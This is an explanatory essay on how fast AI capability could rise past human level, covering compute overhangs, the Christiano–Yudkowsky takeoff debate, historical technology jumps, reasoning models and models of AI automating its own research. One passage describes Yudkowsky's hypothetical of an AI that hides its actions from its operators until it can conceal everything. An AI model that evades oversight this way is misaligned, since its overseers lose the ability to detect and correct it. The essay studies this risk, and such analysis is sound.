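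The present boom looks like the first case, since laboratories use nearly all the chips they can get. But if somebody found a much better method, those chips would still be there, and the situation would resemble the second case.

The training run in the earlier example keeps 100,000 chips busy for 90 days. If a new method gave the same result with a hundredth of the calculation, the laboratory could train an equally good model on those chips in about 22 hours, as long as the work divided among them as well as before. It could also use 1,000 chips for 90 days, or repeat the full run and get a model that would have taken 10 million chips for 90 days under the old method. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so it could not have trained that model in 90 days with the old method, even using all of them.

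The effect on the number of copies could be just as large, though a method that reduces the compute needed for training doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run the finished model. If each copy of a human-level AI needed 100 chips, OpenAI's 1.7 million chips could run 17,000 copies. If the new method cut that to one chip per copy, the same chips could run 1.7 million copies.

This example assumes the new method suits the old chips. Today's AI chips reach their top speed only on dense matrix multiplication, which uses every number in a large grid. Signals in the brain are sparse, with most connections inactive at any moment. A reader of Byrnes's hardware essay raised this as an objection to comparing a brain's operations directly with a gaming chip's. A brain-like method that needed a hundredth of the calculation but ran at a hundredth of the chip's top speed would save no time.

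### How soon the discoverer could use it

Even a method that suited the chips would need a training run. Byrnes expects the run to take a couple of weeks, because researchers would speed it up while the method still seemed unimportant. At the essay's figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP, ten H100s working at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about eight weeks and 40 would take two, neither of which would delay a large laboratory much.

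New methods also tend to start out worse than the old ones. Deep learning was still a marginal field as recently as 2012. Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on Byrnes's essay, argues that developers would first have an inefficient version of a brain-like method, which they would combine with language models and run on the largest clusters available. In his scenario, somebody would have used a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Greenblatt expects the takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

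Byrnes replies that early versions may do only what existing AI can already do, so they would attract little notice. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, a proposal by the writer Gwern, describes a method that might follow this pattern. It would train a hugely oversized network with unusually large weight updates. The network would perform poorly until near the end of training, so a laboratory that judged the method by its early results might well give up on it.

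Both sides of the argument cite the game of Go. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player at hour 15 of a training run to above the best by hour 40. Greenblatt points out that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, and instead estimates that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman level at Go takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects slower gains around the level of top experts, at 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 40,000 times as much compute.

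Much therefore depends on how much hardware the first successful system uses. If it reaches human level on 1,000 chips, a laboratory with 100,000 can give the next version 100 times as much compute, which might be enough for a Go-like leap. If it already fills the largest cluster, there is no overhang left. Greenblatt's expectation seems more likely, because laboratories have good reason to test a promising method at a larger scale before it reaches human level, although this depends on somebody recognising that the method is promising.

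### The Transformer as a test

Among recent inventions, the Transformer comes closest to the kind of idea this argument requires. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over LSTMs was already large at 2017 training budgets and more than four times as large at 2023 budgets. So one idea can bring a very large gain, but part of that gain can depend on having enough hardware. A laboratory that had owned 2023's computers in 2017 would have had a real overhang of unused capacity.

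The Transformer was at least as good as its rivals from the start. If the fitted curves hold for very small runs, an LSTM would do better only below about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, which a gaming chip can finish in a fraction of a second. But partial versions of the Transformer came first. By 2014, researchers had added attention, its central mechanism, to the recurrent networks they used for translation. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, kept attention and dropped the recurrence.

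The transformer's advantage in translation was visible immediately, but its wider effects took years to appear. The first GPT came out in 2018, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. Byrnes notes that during those years developers had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts, both of which a successor could use from the start. A mistaken balance between model size and training text also slowed progress until the Chinchilla paper corrected it in 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake probably lasted because it mattered little in small runs and was expensive to detect in large ones.

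Byrnes and Greenblatt draw opposite lessons from this history. Byrnes thinks that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since the Transformer, apart from that correction, so people seem to get close to the limit of a new idea quickly. Byrnes also argues that a brain-like method that needed little data or compute would be even quicker to refine. Greenblatt replies that a 30-page guide could describe the core of modern language models, yet those models took years of research to reach their present abilities. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because much of that research went into data and reinforcement learning, which Byrnes's tenfold estimate leaves out.

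A successor to the Transformer would probably spread much faster than the original did. If it spread in about a year, as reinforcement learning on checkable problems did in 2025, a hundredfold gain would add about as much as one of the old steps between GPT generations. That would be a large jump, but it would cause a hard takeoff on its own only if a single step of that size carried AI from human level to far beyond it.

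## The case that progress stays continuous

A single new idea could take AI from human level to far beyond it only if nobody had built something nearly as good shortly before, and Paul Christiano thinks somebody almost certainly will have. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is the classic defence of this view, and it supports premise 3 of the cost argument, that each new step in capability is modest and foreseeable. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay section by section in a long online exchange, then argued about how AI would overtake human researchers.

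### The slightly worse version

Christiano's case comes down to three claims:

1. Many people work on anything valuable, so very powerful AI will arrive in a field that has already attracted huge investment.
2. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so it usually comes first.
3. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would change the world almost as much.

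If all three are true, the world will already be changing very fast when the strongest system arrives.

Christiano supports the claim about investment by imagining a company that could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, he reasons, somebody could have raised half as much for an AI that would merely transform the world, and would have wanted the six months of enormous profits. In 2021 he estimated that spending on AI research was around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions. Spending has since grown a lot, with OpenAI alone committing about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

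Christiano expects big jumps mainly in fields that have received little investment. Computer Go was a small field until DeepMind put a large team on it, and progress suddenly sped up. No company could speed up progress that suddenly in a field where its rivals had already spent trillions.

The claim about slightly worse versions would fail if AI lacked a single ingredient and the others were nearly useless without it. Christiano thinks such ingredients have been rare in the history of technology. He discounts the chimpanzee comparison because evolution, unlike AI developers, didn't select for usefulness.

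### The four-year test

Christiano made the prediction testable by defining takeoff as "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He has put the chance of a takeoff that does not meet this definition at about 30 per cent.

A takeoff can pass and still be very fast by ordinary standards. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI can replace people at any work, so that total output is simply human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, the economy grows like this:

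| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output first doubles within a year in year 5. It grew by a factor of 1.98 over the previous four years, and slight growth in human output would take that past 2, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI output went from about 1 per cent of human output to three times human output in five years, and nobody looking at total output would have noticed much before year 2. If AI output grew fivefold a year instead, total output would have risen by only about a third when the first one-year doubling began, and the takeoff would not count as slow.

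Continuous progress can therefore still be fast. The test also allows a hard takeoff at the end. World output could double over four years, and AI could then go from human level to far beyond it in three months.

Yudkowsky objects that world output is the wrong measure to watch. He expects it to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, because regulation and slow adoption hold the economy back more than limits in technology do. He points out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the development time goes to bureaucracy. Building more houses would raise output now, but it is often illegal and would remain so if AI did the building.

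This is a good objection to the test, but a weaker one to Christiano's broader view. If law and custom keep capable AI out of the economy, the test can fail even though AI improved smoothly. Christiano's more important concession is that a hard takeoff becomes very likely if people cannot or will not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day start.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version will exist first, but denies that it must come years earlier or have nearly the same effect. He says that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these didn't fly 80 per cent slower than the Flyer.

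He disputes the link between technology and effect on several grounds. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability. AlphaGo contained little new compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. No company with 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas has a tenth of its value, and no cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions.

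The business examples show how one project could pull far ahead of its rivals, but they are weaker evidence of a jump in ability than they seem. Customers flock to the biggest shop and the most popular currency, so a small lead in quality can produce a huge lead in size.

A stronger argument is that steady progress can have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold in the outside world. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to act without its operators' knowledge. If it can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing, the operators would catch it, so it does nothing until it can hide everything. Its ability to conceal its actions may have grown smoothly, but the operators see no sign of it before the catastrophe.

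Self-improvement could produce a threshold too. Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answers by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before. Raising k by 0.2 per cent, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. If a million neutrons start the process, after 10,000 generations there are about 45 at the lower value and about 22 billion at the higher one.

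"Before" could also mean only a short time before. People went from being mediocre at improving their own ways of thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is very short on the scale of evolution. Yudkowsky suggests the equivalent for AI might be a month or an hour.

He agrees that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build nuclear plants, but draws the opposite lesson from the comparison with chimpanzees. A brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be good enough for nuclear engineering. AI developers might likewise come across a change that adds many abilities they weren't aiming for.

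In his most forceful reply, Yudkowsky asks Christiano for details. For the four-year test to come out as Christiano expects, some AI has to be general enough to double the world economy, but not general enough to improve itself or to lead quickly to something that can. Everyone must also fail to build that stronger system for about four years. Yudkowsky asks what kind of AI this would be and why everyone would be stuck for so long. He accuses Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default, explaining away each exception, and then assuming smooth progress again.

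### When AI overtakes its researchers

Christiano's best answer is that if AI's contribution to AI progress grows smoothly from nothing, it must equal the human contribution before exceeding it. At that point, progress due to AI is about as fast as progress due to people, so doubling AI's impact should take about a year rather than a few weeks. Christiano asks why AI would overtake people only once it can double its ability in ten seconds, without first passing through slower rates.

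This limits how fast AI can be improving at the crossover, but the limit soon stops applying. In Christiano's own illustration, AI first doubles the speed of the whole field, then doubles it again after six months and again three months later. If the intervals kept halving, they would be down to about three weeks after two more doublings, which would be a hard takeoff without a jump.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could locate such a crossover. He asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be. Christiano proposed measuring how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls and how quickly results improve when spending stays the same.

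They also disagreed about coding assistants, which had only just appeared. Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming considerably before any takeoff. Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's Codex had been surprisingly capable from the start, and he expected further jumps.

### Ten large jumps in the history of technology

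Yudkowsky's examples come from memory, and people remember the dramatic cases. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked at 38 trends to try to find out how common jumps are. The group listed inventions that might have caused a jump, chose a quantity that each might have affected, such as the cotton one person could clean in a day, and looked for historical data on it.

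They measured jumps in years of earlier progress. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If an invention takes it to 800, the increase of 200 equals 100 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a jump of 95 years. The group called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years, and large if more. It also judged whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend, since an uneven trend produces apparent jumps by chance.

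Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Ten events caused a jump that was both large and clear:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
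| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
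| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Several of these jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold, much as Yudkowsky's argument suggests. Katja Grace, in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), explains how this happened with aircraft. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not cross the Atlantic nonstop until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By the time they could, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the record-holding liners, so years of gradual improvement showed up in the transatlantic speed record in a single day. If the Wright Flyer had been able to fly that far in 1903, it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the ships.

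The missile is a similar case. A missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots, so the first one to make it was bound to be hundreds of years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. But Grace notes that anyone following the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted this, so a jump in one measure can be foreseeable from another.

Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor depended on recent discoveries in physics. Theory had seemed to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, but the 1987 material superconducted at more than 90.

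Other jumps came where few people were competing to do better. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles up but could barely target anything smaller than a city. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as size or speed, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. Even nuclear weapons weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary bombs for the same explosive power. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

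That pattern favors Christiano, because AI companies compete on overall usefulness, but the support is only indirect. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps are rarer when people put more effort directly into improving something.

### How far this history applies to AI

The study found that large, clear jumps happened about once in 1,000 years per trend, which suggests a chance of roughly 1 per cent in any decade. But those jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress made. The 14 per cent figure is more useful for judging the risk of a takeoff. Going from human level to far beyond it requires a great deal of progress, and the risk depends on what share of that progress might come in one jump, however long the rest takes.

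Both averages are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends with jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from 50 technologies instead and found what appeared to be big jumps in 12. If closer study confirmed a third of those 12, then 4 of the 50 would have had a large, clear jump at some point.

Both AI trends in the study were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess program was never ten years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the leading method of image recognition, was only a few years ahead, although the study had just two years of earlier results to compare it with.

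Measuring jumps in years of progress, however, makes them almost impossible in a field that moves as fast as AI. If AI training improves fourfold a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about a million, and a hundred years is about 10⁶⁰. A new method that made training 1,000 times more efficient overnight would astonish researchers, but it would equal only about five years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count as even a moderate jump.

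The expected path matters just as much. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially. The Royal Navy's ships had in fact been growing faster and faster, along a curve that pointed to infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. (Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, so a curve that points to infinity can also simply stop.)

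In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that still needs checking. If it is right, a jump is a warning that faster progress may follow.

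### Smooth accuracy and sudden success

Whether AI appears to jump can also depend on how people score it. Suppose a task has ten steps, an AI has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then the accuracy per step multiplied by itself ten times. In the invented series below, accuracy rises by about ten percentage points with each new model:

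| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten steps | Task length with an even chance of success | Steps out of ten that a person must fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 step | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.4 steps | 4 |
| 70% | 3% | 1.9 steps | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 3.1 steps | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 6.6 steps | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 steps | 0.1 |

The second column alone shows three models that can hardly do the task, then a leap from 11 to 90 per cent within two releases. In the third column, only the last model is a dramatic improvement, making errors a tenth as often as the previous model.

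In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported that language models acquired some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, suddenly as they grew. They called these abilities emergent because they could not be predicted from the results of smaller models. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that all-or-nothing scoring produced many of these leaps. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved gradually with size.

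This weakened the evidence that abilities appear suddenly, but the thresholds are still real. Which column matters depends on how people use the AI. If somebody checks every step and corrects the mistakes, each release saves a little more work, as the last column shows. Christiano describes this kind of progress, in which weaker systems are already valuable. If the AI has to work alone, its usefulness follows the second column and seems to arrive all at once. The same would be true of an AI's ability to hide its actions from its operators.

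METR's "time horizon", one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, resembles the third column. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. According to *Agent economics* (2026), Toby Ord found that AI agents fail at a roughly constant rate as they work. An agent that has a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task has about a 25 per cent chance at two hours and 6 per cent at four. If the failure rate is constant, halving it doubles the time horizon, so a small improvement in accuracy can greatly lengthen the time horizon of an AI that is already reliable.

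METR (2026) distinguishes the score an AI reaches at the highest reasonable spending from the least spending needed to reach a fixed score. If no model can solve a problem at any price, the cost of solving it is effectively infinite. When a new model first solves it, perhaps for $1,000, the cost falls from infinity to that amount in one release, even if the model's overall score is only slightly better than its predecessor's.

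### Reasoning models as a test

The best recent test of Christiano's view began in 2024, when OpenAI released the first of the reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning and write out long chains of reasoning before they reply.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress: Epoch's index of general capability, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity in finite time, and checked how well each predicted the following months.

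Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. This may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. There was also only about a year of earlier data, which may have been too little to detect a change.

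Three of the four measures showed progress speeding up, but those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, as reinforcement learning requires. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up as much. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the data well, so it is unclear from the results whether progress changed pace in 2024 or had been accelerating all along.

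In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord (2025) examined where the improvement came from by comparing an ordinary model with the reasoning model developers had made from it, run with different amounts of reasoning. On the hardest level of the MATH mathematics test, reinforcement learning raised the score by 6 percentage points when the length of the answers stayed the same. Letting the model reason up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. Ord therefore credits 82 per cent of the gain to extra computing at the time of use. On two other tests, he puts that share at 63 and 92 per cent.

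If this is right, much of the apparent leap came from using more computation on each answer, and the same chips could produce only a thirtieth as many of the longest answers.

The split somewhat understates the contribution of training, though. A model without the reinforcement learning couldn't have made good use of 30 times as much reasoning, so the 28 points depended on both training and inference. Ord's method assigns all of them to inference because it measures the effect of training first, when the reasoning is still short.

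### A jump, a steeper slope or a higher running cost

Reasoning models brought a small jump. Ho cites a gain for the first of them equivalent, on some tests, to using ten times the pretraining compute. At a fourfold improvement a year, that is about 20 months of progress. A weaker version, chain-of-thought prompting, had also come first, as Christiano would expect.

Higher running costs seem to explain more of the first reasoning models' gains than of later gains. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues, in reply to Ord, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. An ability that needs 30 times as much reasoning when it first appears may soon need far less.

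Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that a rising cost per task can be misleading. Suppose an AI does an hour's work for $5 where a person would charge $100, and its successor does eight hours' work for $40 where a person would charge $800. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but the AI still costs 5 per cent as much as the person. Only a rise in that percentage would mean that the developer had bought the improvement with extra computing. Redwood Research suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came without such a rise. The gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a likely exception, since it probably relied on much more computing relative to the cost of human work.

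That leaves the steeper slope as the most important change, and it may not last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from 100 times as much inference. Such increases were feasible at first because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. As Epoch AI points out, the evidence for this ratio is thin, and it comes from benchmark data on OpenAI's models. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicts an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

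Christiano's view therefore held up well on whether progress would jump, and coding assistants improved through a long series of releases, much as he had predicted. But the pace of this steady progress was not predictable. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have given a speed that was wrong by a factor of two or three. If AI were three years from going far beyond human level, one more speedup of that size would cut the time to between 12 and 18 months, and two would cut it to between four and nine months.

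## How AI that does AI research could speed itself up

AI progress could speed up much further if AI took over AI research. Better AI would find better methods sooner, and those methods would produce still better AI. If progress keeps accelerating this way on the same hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Ordinary improvements that come sooner and sooner would be enough to cause one, without a jump.

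Chan and colleagues estimate how much research a leading laboratory's chips could do. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens equals a day of a researcher's work, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

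The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models, but it might cost far more at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers an AI that needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, though they would get cheaper to run as their software improved.

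### A laboratory where AIs write papers

A huge workforce makes progress faster, but progress keeps accelerating only if the workforce grows faster than research gets harder. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model that measures progress in papers. A laboratory starts with one AI, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI needs only half as much computing power, so the same hardware can run two copies. The table shows what happens next if each further doubling of efficiency takes either 3 or 1.5 times as many papers as the last.

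| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, it also takes 50 per cent longer, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, it takes a quarter less time than the last, and all the doublings together take eight months. Research gets harder in both cases. The dividing line is exactly twice as many papers, because the number of AIs also doubles each time.

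### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe the same loop with an equation that economists use to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises over time (t). E is research effort, the amount of research under way at a given moment. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional effort speeds up discovery. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder research gets as software improves. If β is 0, every doubling of quality takes the same effort, and the higher β is, the more effort each doubling takes compared with the last.

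Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, effort rises in proportion to quality, so E = kA, where k is a constant. The growth rate is then:

k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each time quality doubles, the additional effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done doubles. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 when the number of papers triples and 1.7 when it rises by half.

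The step from E to kA is easy to justify if better software only reduces the compute needed to run AI, since doubling efficiency then allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same chips. If better software makes AI smarter instead, nobody knows how many additional researchers that is worth, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption of simple proportion potentially questionable. The assumption could understate the gain, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

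### How large r might be

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought's roughest estimate covers algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, so r is about 4.

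Estimates from areas closer to AI are lower. Forethought cites research by Epoch AI that put r at 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for computer chess. Chan and colleagues rely on a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Its central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three. But the 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two extend well below 1, so the data for those areas are also compatible with progress that fades.

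The measurements could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out anyone who contributed ideas from a neighbouring field. They also measured how efficiently models train, although the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently models run. They mostly left out gains from fine-tuning, scaffolds and entirely new abilities. Forethought thinks including these gains might raise r to between 1 and 4, but then lowers its estimate to account for fixed hardware.

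Whatever r is now, it can't stay above 1 forever, because a fixed set of chips can support only so much intelligence. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to be just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. Similarly, humans were the first beings on Earth able to do science, but are probably not the most intelligent beings possible.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

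Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their figure for how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times faster after about eight and a half doublings, which they round up to nine. Those nine doublings take about 17 months in total. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

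In this model, most of the acceleration comes at the end. The pace takes nine and a half months to double, but it becomes infinite less than two months after reaching ten times its starting level.

The λ of 1.40 is a weak point. In the standard version of the model, λ can't exceed 1, because people working at the same time get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 means that ten times as many researchers make progress 25 times as fast. The estimate probably includes the effect of something else, such as the rapid growth in compute over the same years, although λ might be that high if researchers helped one another enormously.

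Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lowers β to 0.72, and the tenfold speedup then takes 23 months. Davidson's earlier best guess, that software must double five times for the pace to double once, corresponds to a gap between λ and β of only 0.2. At that value it takes 31 months:

| Assumption | Doublings of software for the pace to double | Improvement in software before the pace is ten times higher | Months, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months | Months, if the first doubling takes 1 month |
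|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | 2.6 | 370-fold | 17 | 4 |
| Same r, with λ = 1 | 3.6 | 3,900-fold | 23 | 5 |
| Davidson's earlier best guess | 5 | 100,000-fold | 31 | 7 |

The last column matters because the 17-month calculation starts at today's pace, and a laboratory that suddenly had millions of AI researchers would probably start faster. Forethought guesses that software might then double every month or two. If the first doubling took a month, every figure would fall to between a fifth and a quarter of its value, which would bring even Davidson's slower acceleration close to the speed of a hard takeoff.

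The third column shows how much software has to improve in the model to produce the speed-up. On Davidson's figure, software has to improve 100,000-fold on the same chips before progress is ten times faster, which is as large as MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of the whole efficiency gap between AI training and the human brain. If r fell below 1 along the way, progress would start to slow down long before reaching ten times its starting pace.

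Software could improve very quickly for a year even if each doubling takes longer than the last. In one of Forethought's examples, AIs can already do all AI research at the start, r is 0.7, and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. In this model, a takeoff can therefore last less than a year without r being above 1, although an explosion requires it.

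### A threshold for laboratories that still employ people

The calculations so far assume that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop has to be while people still do part of the research. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, training compute or any other outside input.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds just as many. They also assume that doubling efficiency requires doubling research inputs (r = 1), since both have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 more points double research productivity, or roughly 15 per cent for each point.

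Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this measure, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

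Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point over the same range. Research as a whole also speeds up by less than an engineer's work does, because it depends on experiments too.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If r were between 1.2 and 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, each point would need to add only 8 to 13 per cent, and the 9 per cent figure would be close to the threshold or already past it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining but could become so soon, because each point now adds more than it used to. The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 barely raised research productivity, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised it a lot.

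### Acceleration that is narrow or temporary

Even a self-sustaining loop might not make AI far better than humans at everything. The loop needs only the skills that improve AI software, and AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at optimising algorithms while its other skills improve much more slowly. Mathematics and programming would probably improve quickly too, but work that is hard to check or depends on scarce data might not. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one.

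A narrow acceleration could still turn into a broad one. A system that is superhuman only at improving benchmark scores might discover a form of continual learning that lets models learn from very few examples while they work, which would help with almost every task.

The loop could also stall because too little is left to improve. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's compute use to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement lowers it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It starts like an explosion but stalls when the part that AI can't improve uses nearly all the compute.

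The top speed of the chips also sets a low limit on how much faster programs can run. AI is likely to help most with speeding up programs, because anyone can measure a program's speed within minutes, whereas finding out whether a new model design works on a large scale takes much longer.

### What the laboratories report

In figures published by Anthropic, Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026.

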